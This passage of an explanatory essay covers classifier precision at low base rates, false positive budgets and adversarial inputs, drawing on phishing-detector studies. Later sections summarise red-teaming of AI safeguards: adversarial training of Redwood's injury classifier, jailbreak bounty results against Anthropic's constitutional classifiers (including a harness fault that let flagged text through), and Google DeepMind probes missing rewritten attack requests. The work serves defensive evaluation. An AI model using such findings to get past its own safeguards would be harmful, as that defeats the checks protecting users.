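To make the benchmark, they also removed near-duplicates within the test set, discarded some of the phishing pages that their own classifiers had labelled correctly with high confidence, and added about 1,000 harmless pages from 173 frequently imitated brands. According to a copy of the dataset's description on Hugging Face, the test set had 76,876 phishing pages and 91,260 harmless ones. The benchmark kept about 28,500 phishing pages and 90,300 harmless ones. The phishing pages fell by nearly two thirds and the harmless ones by very little, which suggests that the phishing pages were much more repetitive.

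Finally, Dalton and colleagues combined the harmless pages with random samples of the phishing pages to make 975 test sets, with base rates from 0.05% to 5%. A set with a base rate of 0.05% contains only about 45 phishing pages, too few for a reliable result, so they averaged the results from 586 sets at that rate. They needed only five sets at 5%.

### The same classifier at six base rates

The best of the four classifiers tested was GTE, a language model that converts text into numbers, which was trained further on the addresses and code of the training pages. The table gives its average precision when its threshold (the score above which it flags a page) is set to catch 90% of the phishing pages. The last column is calculated from the formula.

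| Share of pages that are phishing | Test sets | Precision at 90% recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (whole benchmark) | 1 | 97.5% | 0.74% |
| 5% | 5 | 85.8% | 0.79% |
| 1% | 29 | 54.3% | 0.77% |
| 0.5% | 59 | 37.4% | 0.76% |
| 0.1% | 296 | 15.6% | 0.49% |
| 0.05% | 586 | 8.9% | 0.46% |

Precision fell from 97.5% at the highest base rate to 8.9% at the lowest, even though the implied false positive rate also fell, by a factor of 1.6. In the whole benchmark, the classifier caught about 25,600 phishing pages and flagged about 670 harmless ones. In a typical set with a base rate of 0.05%, it caught about 41 phishing pages and flagged about 415 harmless ones. Precision dropped because the odds of phishing had fallen by a factor of more than 600.

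Even that small change may be partly an effect of averaging. With 45 phishing pages in a set, the threshold needed to catch 90% of them depends on the few that are hardest to detect, so it varies a lot between sets. Sets that allow a high threshold have very high precision, which raises the average. The false positive rate calculated from that average is then lower than the true average rate.

High base rates can also make classifiers seem more alike than they are. On the whole benchmark, the simplest model, a linear classifier, had a precision of 90%, not far below GTE's 97.5%, and both would have looked excellent on a test set where half the pages were phishing. But the linear classifier's implied false positive rate was more than four times GTE's, and at a base rate of 0.05% its precision was only 1.5%.

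Developers can raise precision by accepting lower recall. With a higher threshold, GTE caught 80.3% of the phishing pages in the whole benchmark with a precision of 99.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Lowering recall by ten percentage points removed about six out of seven false alarms. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same at a base rate of 0.05%, precision would be about 28%, which is three times as high as before, but most warnings would still be wrong.

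The figures may be too optimistic. To protect people's privacy, Dalton and colleagues removed the query string, the part of an address after the question mark, from harmless addresses but not from phishing ones. A classifier can therefore learn to treat query strings as a sign of phishing, and would then do worse on the open web, where harmless addresses often have them. Discarding easy phishing pages had the opposite effect, because it made the benchmark harder than the original test set.

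Dalton and colleagues also did not measure the base rate in any deployed system. They say only that it is much lower than in public test sets and varies with the source of the addresses and the design of the system. A classifier that checks addresses reported by suspicious users will have a much higher base rate than one that checks every page a browser opens, so developers can't assume that precision measured on one will hold for the other.

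### How the harmless tail fills an error budget

The false positive rate is an average over all kinds of harmless page, just as accuracy is an average over all inputs:

F = Σ h_g × f_g

Here h_g is the share of harmless inputs that belong to group g, and f_g is the share of that group that the classifier flags. A rare group can contribute a large part of the total if the classifier flags many of its members.

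Suppose 0.5% of harmless pages belong to subpopulations that the classifier handles badly, such as the login pages of small regional banks, and it flags a fifth of them. These pages alone produce a false positive rate of 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%. In the first example above, they would account for all 99 false alarms, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the other 98,400 or so harmless pages.

The overall precision of 91% would also overstate the reliability of warnings about regional banks. Suppose 20 of the 1,100 phishing pages imitate such banks and the classifier catches 18. With the 99 false alarms, that makes 117 warnings about pages that look like a regional bank's, and only 15% are correct. If the banks' customers learn to ignore these warnings, they will also ignore the 18 correct ones.

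A false positive budget is the highest false positive rate that developers will accept. In the earlier example of 90,000 training addresses, singletons made up 9% of all addresses and 60% of the harmful ones, so an estimated 8.5% of future harmless addresses will come from unseen subpopulations. With a budget of 0.1%, a classifier can flag at most 1.2% of these, even if it makes no other false alarms. If the base rate is 0.05% and the developers want 90% precision at 90% recall, the budget is 0.005%, and the classifier can flag at most about one in 1,700.

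Those pages include the ones with the fewest relevant training examples. Developers can keep reducing errors on large shops and newspapers because they have thousands of examples of each, but this does not remove the errors on unseen subpopulations. A higher threshold reduces false alarms on unfamiliar harmless pages but makes the classifier miss more unfamiliar phishing. Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs for review have a similar problem, since most unfamiliar inputs are harmless too.

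This calculation shows only that a small tail can account for the whole false positive budget. Errors spread evenly over all harmless pages could produce the same false positive rate, and PhreshPhish does not report which kinds of harmless page its classifiers flagged. In a blog post, Google (2010) wrote that, in its experience, the harmless sites its phishing classifier flagged had usually been built to distribute spam or might be involved in other suspicious activity. This suggests that false alarms were concentrated in unusual kinds of site, but Google gave no counts.

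### What happens to a budget when harmless inputs change

To limit the false positive rate to 1%, developers score a set of harmless inputs and choose a threshold that 99% of them fall below. This works if later harmless inputs have similar scores. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to email classifiers when the scores differ.

Privacy rules make it hard for organisations such as hospitals to collect and label legitimate mail, so they may have to choose a classifier's threshold using public collections of email, which are often old. Hakim and colleagues trained and calibrated classifiers on a well-known phishing collection and on legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a public collection from 2002. They then tested the classifiers on DataPhish 2025, which contains 3,075 original emails, each with three versions rewritten by language models.

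All versions of each email stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. An earlier evaluation split the emails at random, and 96% of the test emails had another version in the training set.

| Method | Harmless 2025 mail flagged | Phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 22.9% | 98.2% |
| Classifier using a language model's numerical summary of each email | 20.2% | 99.7% |
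| Comparison with similar phishing and legitimate emails | 22.5% | 100.0% |
| CyberCane, the researchers' own detector | 5.4% | 86.4% |

The first three methods had false alarm rates at least 20 times the intended 1%. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. If 1% of the hospital's mail were phishing, about half of all alarms would be correct at a 1% false alarm rate, but only about one in 21 at 20.2%.

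Even when Hakim and colleagues raised the threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration data, the best of the three methods flagged 8.9% of legitimate 2025 mail. The calibration data contained only about 400 legitimate emails, so the threshold depends partly on chance. But the results are averages over five random splits, and all three methods far exceeded the false-positive budget.

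To find the cause, Hakim and colleagues trained the classifiers on phishing written by people and tested them on phishing rewritten by language models, but took the legitimate mail for both from the same source. None of the methods flagged more than 1.2% of legitimate mail, so the false alarms came from the change in legitimate mail. The classifiers still scored most phishing above most legitimate mail, but the legitimate mail of 2025 scored higher than that of 2002, so much more of it crossed the old threshold.

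The variety of the calibration mail made a large difference. The first two classifiers flagged 8.8% and 10.6% of legitimate 2025 mail when calibrated on a broad collection from 2008, but 71.7% and 93.6% when calibrated on a single academic mailing list, because most everyday email is unlike anything on such a list. When Hakim and colleagues instead calibrated on DataPhish and tested on the older collections, none of the methods exceeded the budget on average.

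These failures are much broader than the regional bank example. A group that makes up 0.5% of legitimate mail cannot produce a false positive rate of 20%, so most of the excess false positives must come from kinds of mail that are common in the new data and absent, rare or different in the old. DataPhish also differs from a real inbox because three quarters of its emails are rewrites, but rewriting cannot fully explain the failures. In tests that used only the older collections, trained classifiers still went well over budget in four of six combinations, flagging between 7.6% and 58.4% of legitimate mail.

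Hakim and colleagues have an interest in this result, because it makes CyberCane, their proposed alternative to the classifiers that failed, look more useful. CyberCane scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing and uses legitimate mail only to set the threshold. The researchers also chose the test after a preliminary experiment in which an ordinary classifier exceeded its budget. They declare no conflict of interest and no outside funding.

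The result is more credible because Hakim and colleagues recorded their success criteria before each experiment, released their code and data splits, and published results that do not favour their detector, CyberCane. It flagged 26.9% of legitimate 2025 mail when they calibrated it on the academic mailing list. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose language model they had not trained for the task, did better, flagging 0.2% of legitimate mail and catching 83.7% of phishing. But Llama took much longer per email, and the hospital would have to send it the text of its mail, with personal details removed.

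Hakim and colleagues also tried to correct the thresholds with unlabelled mail from the new source. This reduced the false alarms, but the ordinary classifiers that started from SpamAssassin or the 2008 collection still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate 2025 mail. When training, calibration and test mail all came from the same source, the same methods flagged 0.8% to 1.6%. An organisation that can label some of its own legitimate mail therefore has a much better chance of staying within its limit on false alarms.

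## What changes when attackers choose the inputs?

The login page of a small regional bank may be missing from a training set by chance. The classifier may then mislabel it, but only as often as people visit pages like it. Phishers, however, have a reason to look for pages the classifier misses and send them to as many people as they can. A gap in the training data can therefore cause many more errors once a phisher finds it than it would if inputs arrived by chance.

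Test results give no warning of this, because test error is an average over natural frequencies. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) note in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, errors measured on a sample stop reflecting the true error rate once the distribution changes. For harmful inputs, the average is

miss rate = Σ a_g × m_g

Here a_g is the share of harmful inputs that belong to group g, and m_g is the share of that group that the classifier misses. Developers measure the miss rate at the current values of a_g, but attackers decide what those values will be later. If all attackers moved to the group with the highest m_g, the overall miss rate would rise to that value, however rare the group had been. Worst-group accuracy measures this same worst case, but here attackers have a motive to bring it about. They have much less influence over harmless inputs, so they can change the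 false positive rate less.

Suppose 0.2% of phishing variants belong to one subpopulation, and the classifier misses half of these and catches everything else. Its recall is 99.9%. On average, a phisher will need about 1,000 attempts to get a variant through when picking at random, but only two when they know which subpopulation is weak and pick from it.

### How repeated attempts add up

Even without that knowledge, an attacker can succeed by trying often enough. If a classifier misses one variant in 1,000 and an attacker tries 1,000 independent variants, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 63%. For a miss rate q and k attempts, the formula is

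chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Miss rate | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The same expression gave the chance that a random sample misses a rare subpopulation, but now more attempts help the attacker, rather than the developer, find rare inputs. If a classifier's miss rate falls to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much of an obstacle that is depends on the time and money each attempt takes. Language models have made phishing text much easier to vary. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* that these models can produce it at a scale difficult to reach by hand.

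The most doubtful assumption behind the 63% figure is that the attempts are independent. A thousand variants of one page may be so similar that the classifier catches all of them or none. If there are only ten distinct designs, with a hundred copies of each, and all copies of a design get the same result, the attacker has effectively made ten attempts, with a 1% chance that at least one succeeds.

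The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can improve the odds, which makes 63% too low. It may be too high if the service blocks an account after a few suspicious attempts, or if the developers update the classifier between attempts. A variant that passes is useful to the attacker only if it still works. A phishing page, for example, may get past the classifier but no longer look enough like a bank's page to deceive anyone.

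### How one success makes a rare input common

A phisher who finds a variant that gets past the classifier has good reason to reuse it. A classifier that catches 999 of 1,000 equally common variants has a recall of 99.9%. If attackers start using the remaining variant for 10% of all phishing, recall falls to about 90%, and if they use it for half, recall falls to about 50%. The classifier hasn't changed, and the developers' original measurement was correct when they made it.

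One campaign of this size produced about half of the phishing pages in Google's 2009 data. Google's blacklist contained those pages, so the example shows how common one design can become, but not that the classifier missed it.

Copies of one template also make the Good-Turing estimate too low, even though attackers may have a new template ready for the following week.

Attackers can also change what a familiar feature indicates. If phishers move onto a hosting service that used to carry almost only harmless pages, an address on that service becomes a stronger sign of phishing. Tamang and colleagues distinguish changes in how often inputs occur from changes in how inputs relate to labels, and phishers can cause both at once.

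The networks that Tsai and colleagues trained did much worse on addresses from the two years after their training data ended. Attackers probably caused part of this decline, but harmless addresses also changed over those years. In the email experiments by Hakim and colleagues, newer legitimate mail alone caused most of the false alarms. A drop in accuracy over time therefore does not by itself show how much attackers contributed.

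### What frequent retraining can recover

A successful phishing variant becomes easier to learn as it spreads. Once it accounts for a large share of phishing, developers can collect thousands of examples, and the next version of the classifier will probably catch it. How much this helps depends on how long the campaign lasts compared with the time between updates.

Suppose a campaign sends the same number of messages every hour for three days and begins at a random point in the update cycle. Suppose also that developers have correct labels immediately and that one update stops the campaign completely. With daily updates, the new model is deployed half a day into the campaign on average and stops about 83% of the messages. Weekly updates stop only 21% on average, because many campaigns end before the next update. If the campaign lasts six hours, even daily updates stop only about 12% of the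 messages.

Google's researchers found that phishing attacks rarely lasted more than a few days, so daily retraining could plausibly catch much of a typical campaign. Google later found that most unsafe sites exist for less than 10 minutes, but retraining can still help because one campaign can use hundreds of these sites. A classifier that has learned the campaign's template can recognise it on a site created after training ended.

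Retraining doesn't protect people who received the first messages. It also helps little against an attacker who sends a page to only a few chosen victims, since that page may never appear in anyone's data. When labels come from existing detectors, as Google's did, retraining can reinforce the classifier's own mistakes.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Developers can also search for failures themselves and train on what they find, which is called adversarial training. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a test of this method. Its researchers wanted to prepare for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average performance is not enough.

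In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless task to stand in for preventing catastrophic failures. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. They chose this task because people without special training could recognise most failures.

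The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, each combining an excerpt from fan fiction with a continuation written by a language model. Three rounds of adversarial training followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used software that helped them find failures faster. These rounds supplied about 1,500, 12,500 and 4,900 labelled passages respectively. In the main comparison, the researchers removed an equal number of the original passages each time, so that no classifier could do better just by having more data.

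They then tested four classifiers, the original and one from each round, on 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each classifier missed two or three of these, but the threshold was so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. This was acceptable for a story generator, which could write another continuation with almost no loss of quality according to human raters, but a browser that blocked a quarter of all harmless pages would be useless.

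The random test showed no meaningful difference between the four classifiers, but deliberate search did:

| How contractors searched | Average time to find a failure, original classifier | Average time to find a failure, final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the software tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without them | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The team had estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random passages would cost about $10,000. With the tools, contractors could find one for about $8. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the contractors' examples were borderline cases in which an injury was only implied, but it shows that a low error rate on random passages is a poor guide to how hard failures are to find by searching for them.

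The later classifiers caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones, and passages that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too. Adversarial training had therefore corrected some existing failures without creating many new ones. This is an improvement, but doubling the time needed to find a failure is a small gain compared with the original aim of a classifier in which nobody could find any.

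The researchers later wrote that their first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random passages, and severe failures remained. After about 40 minutes with the tools, one researcher found a passage that described an explicit, fatal injury but that the classifier rated only 0.10% likely to be injurious.

They also found that the classifier had barely learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held back for validation, although most such passages contained injuries. They suspected that part of the measured gain came from recognising the contractors' writing. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of examples, so contractors could keep repeating whatever worked.

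The team did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general. The classifier had only 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), and a larger model or more frequent updates might have done better.

### Classifiers that screen requests to language models

AI companies now face this problem in their own products. Some people try to get language models to help with weapons or cyberattacks by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Several companies therefore run separate classifiers that check requests, replies or both.

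*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. The researchers began with a set of written rules, called a constitution, that listed the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model generated requests and replies for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and machine-written imitations of known attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless text. The training set's coverage depended on what the rules and the descriptions of attacks led the model to generate, so the set was not a representative sample of users' requests.

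The classifiers raised the system's refusal rate for jailbreak attempts in an automated test from 14% to over 95%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% of attempts still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer within 16 attempts. Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. They argue that a person without expertise would need many reliable, detailed answers to do serious harm, so one success helps them much less than it helps a phisher.

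They invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than a public service could accept. The improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. In a later summary, Anthropic reported that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

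Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first used one classifier for requests and another for replies. The second read each reply together with the request. The third used a classifier that needed little computation to select suspicious conversations for a more accurate one. The fourth used a probe for the first check, which is a very small classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses the numbers a language model already computes internally as it processes text. Testers sought answers to eight dangerous questions, and the researchers counted a high-risk failure when an attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

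| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk failures | Attempts per failure | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a more accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

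The last design has the lowest failure rate, but a single failure is weak evidence of an improvement. If it failed as often as the third design, a test of 198,000 attempts would produce one failure or none about half the time. The tests also differed in other ways. For example, the researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the third design.

These attempts were far from independent. The person who found the last design's only failure needed 30 of the estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the testers' average pace, 30 hours is about 3,400 attempts. The average of 198,000 attempts per failure is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a skilled and persistent attacker would need. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

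Anthropic measured the last design's refusal rate by running the system for a month alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its language models. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some harmful ones. If one query in 100,000 were a genuine attempt to get dangerous information, and the system caught every one, only about one refusal in 50 would be correct.

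Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Because such requests are rare, they chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In a test set drawn partly from real traffic, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks much more closely.

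Some failures came from a gap in the training data rather than attackers' skill. Two simpler probes, trained only on shorter inputs, missed 88% and 99% of attacks in very long ones. Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the miss rate to 1.3% for one type of probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe had a different design and missed 3.0% without training on long inputs.

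The selected probe missed 8.6% of ordinary attack requests but 42% of those that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model used as a classifier for comparison, also missed 8.6% of the ordinary requests, and 21% of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

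## Do larger models and better-chosen data remove the problem?

A classifier can be right about a kind of page that was missing from its training set. Suppose the training set contains Slovenian news sites, phishing pages in a dozen languages and the login pages of Austrian banks, but no Slovenian bank. The login page of a small Slovenian bank then combines a familiar language, password form and layout in a new way. A large model that has learned about each of these separately may need no further examples to classify the page correctly.

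If models usually work this way, counting unseen subpopulations greatly exaggerates the danger. Suppose we describe every page by the organisation it belongs to or imitates, its language and its hosting service. With 2,000 organisations, 50 languages and 200 hosting services, there are 20 million combinations, and a training set of 90,000 pages contains fewer than one in 200 of them. But those combinations are made from only 2,250 parts. Even if the organisations' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest organisation should appear five or six times, and the chance of missing it is about 0.4%. The training set therefore covers nearly everything for a model that learns the parts and how to combine them.

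This is consistent with the mathematics of sampling, because the number of subpopulations depends on the model. A model with a better internal representation treats more inputs as alike, so there are fewer subpopulations and the missing mass is smaller for the same training set. Feldman's worst case, in which a classifier can only guess the label of an unseen subpopulation, may then hardly ever occur.

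A model can reliably classify an unfamiliar combination only if its parts are in the training data and combine in a regular way. A credit union's real login page may combine the same parts as most phishing pages, and a model that has learned the phishing pattern better will still misclassify the page, with more confidence.

### Familiar objects in new combinations

The clearest evidence for transfer comes from CLIP models, which learn from captioned images to judge how well a text fits an image. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP models on two collections of captioned photographs. For each model, they picked out the test items whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never together.

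Given a caption, the models ranked the right image among their top ten choices about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. They did slightly worse on new combinations when finding the right caption for an image, but still did well.

The number of training examples of each object predicted how well a model would do on a combination of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of these counts, which for two objects is the square root of their product. The rarest object therefore limits performance on the combination. If one object appears in a million training images and the other in 100, the mean is 10,000. Adding 900 images of the rarer object raises the mean to about 31,600, while adding 900 of the common one barely changes it.

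Some of the combinations treated as new may have been in the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging program also found it. Captions often leave out things in the background, so two objects may have appeared together in many photographs without being counted. The study also covers only physical objects, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect the pattern to be less predictable when a model must work out which property belongs to which object. Phishing detection is closer to that harder case, because a bank's logo is suspicious only on a domain the bank doesn't own.

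### How many examples a rare concept needs

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the parts themselves. CLIP can sort images into classes that its developers never chose, because users only have to supply the class names. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, which suggests that the model has had no examples of the classes. To check whether that was true, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in five collections of training data.

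Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal gain required about ten times as many examples as the last. The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they examined models trained entirely on synthetic images. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections.

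The same study also contains good evidence for transfer. The table gives the average classification accuracy of three CLIP models by how many examples of a concept the researchers counted in the training data.

| Training data | No examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| 12 million pairs | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
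| 400 million pairs | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

The model with the least data was almost useless on concepts with no counted examples, while the model with the most data got 60% of them right. The model with the most data did no better on concepts with one to ten examples than on those with none. It had also learned more about concepts with no counted examples than the smallest model had about concepts with thousands. This is hard to explain unless it learned a great deal from related images.

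However, Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main graphs because their method can miss examples, which makes a count of zero unreliable. It could miss more in a collection of 400 million pairs than in one of 3 million. The models also differ in size and design, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They compared 40 models on this test and on ImageNet, whose classes are more common. Among models trained on the same two billion pairs, accuracy on the rare concepts rose from 41.8% for a model with 151 million parameters to 63.5% for one with 2.5 billion. Accuracy on ImageNet rose less, from 66.6% to 80.1%, so the larger model had a smaller gap between common and rare concepts.

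The best model still scored 11.5 percentage points lower on the rare concepts (71.9%) than on ImageNet (83.4%). Another model had the same ImageNet score but only 67.3% on the rare concepts. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since many of the rare concepts are species or aircraft variants that look very similar.

### Rare facts in current language models

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and several 2026 studies measured how well they handle rare facts. Phishing detectors often depend on such facts, for example which domain a particular bank uses.

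In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to continue. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it in four ways without the passage.

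GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it could immediately recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. It could therefore immediately recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones.

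When the model reasoned before answering, it recalled about 83% of the rare facts it had stored and 96% of the popular ones. Reasoning takes time, though, and a browser has only milliseconds for each address. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which has no page for most small businesses, so the model may have stored much less about the kinds of organisation that are rare on the open web.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that standard quality filters would remove from training data, and found 1,094 facts on which sources disagreed, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They then tested whether 32 models could give both documented answers from memory.

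| Model | Both answers | One answer | Neither, or an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Larger models store far more of the tail. The smallest Qwen model failed on four questions in five, and the largest on fewer than one in ten. The low scores for giving both answers are harder to interpret. Some of the less common answers are probably mistakes, and a model that gives only the usual date for Mother Teresa's birth may serve its user well. But models gave both answers more often when more web pages supported the less common one, so its frequency still seems to matter. Pan and colleagues could measure that frequency only in a public collection of web pages, because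 companies rarely disclose their training data.

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found that GPT-5 wrote more accurate long answers than smaller models at every level of subject popularity, but that models still made more errors about rare subjects. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the effect of popularity depended on the model. GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the relevant facts about well-known subjects and 34% of those about obscure ones, but its statements about well-known subjects were correct less often (62% compared with 69%).

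### Language models as phishing detectors

General-purpose language models are a good test of transfer because they can judge phishing pages without training for the task. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) gave six of these models the address, code and screenshot of each of 19,131 phishing pages and 243 harmless ones. The models could answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain". Ji and Kim also tested Phishpedia, an older detector that compares logos with a list of known brands.

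| Detector | Phishing flagged | Phishing "uncertain" | Harmless flagged | Harmless "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama | 70.1% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 30.9% |
| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 caught far more phishing than Phishpedia, which recognises only brands on its list. Even after Ji and Kim added 190 brands to the list, Phishpedia caught only 43% of the phishing. The language models needed no list, as one would expect from the argument from transfer.

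They did worse on harmless pages. If 1% of pages were phishing, only about a quarter of GPT-4.1's warnings would be correct, given its false positive rate of 2.9%. If 0.05% were phishing, fewer than one in 60 would be correct. Its "uncertain" answers are no easier to use, because if 1% of pages were phishing, it would give that answer for about 22,000 harmless pages and 52 phishing pages out of every 100,000 pages.

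These estimates are rough because Ji and Kim had only 243 harmless pages, and GPT-4.1 flagged seven of them. The true rate for similar pages could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.8%. According to a summary of the model's explanations, all seven pages asked for personal data and had addresses that looked suspicious or did not seem to match the brand. A small bank's login page could easily fit that description.

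Ji and Kim also left out most of the tail. Their source contained phishing pages imitating 1,628 brands, but they kept only the 200 most common, which accounted for 98% of the pages. The other 1,428 brands had about four pages each. The harmless pages also came from brands that phishers imitate, so the study provides little evidence about small organisations.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how well three models detect phishing from the web address alone. It used 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing, and tested each model first without examples (zero-shot) and then with six labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot). The error rates below follow from the published results.

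| Model | Phishing missed, no examples | Phishing missed, six examples | Harmless flagged, no examples | Harmless flagged, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 11.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 19.0% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

All three models missed less phishing when given six examples, though six examples cannot cover many kinds of phishing. Grok's false positive rate more than doubled, so part of its improvement came from flagging more addresses of every kind. Claude missed less phishing and also had a lower false positive rate, so the examples did more than raise its tendency to flag addresses.

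The balanced test makes these results look better than they would in use. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also gave the models no examples and tested them on two sets of 1,000 addresses, each with only ten phishing addresses. In one set, Claude caught nine of the ten but also flagged 118 harmless addresses, so only 7% of its warnings were correct. Across all models and both sets, this precision ranged from about 7% to 28%.

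The published precision figures for these sets are much higher, between 54% and 64%, because they average precision for phishing addresses with precision for harmless ones, which is almost 100%. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia argue more generally in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that common evaluation methods hide how models perform on rare cases.

The language models in these two studies are older than current ones, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But the lowest false positive rate in either table of language models is 1.2%, more than 200 times the rate of one in 20,000 needed for 90% precision at a base rate of 0.05%.

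A detector can also look up what it has not learned. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can open a page, inspect its images, follow its links and search the web. In a test on 2,765 addresses from social media, 516 of them phishing, the system caught 91% of the phishing with the search tool and 76% without it. A classifier that had led on a standard benchmark, but read only the address, caught 80%. Many of the links used address shorteners or large hosting platforms, so the address itself revealed little.

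Because the system searches for banks it doesn't recognize, they don't have to be in the training data. However, it needed about 4.5 seconds per address, which is fast enough to check suspicious links in the background but far too slow to check every address a browser opens.

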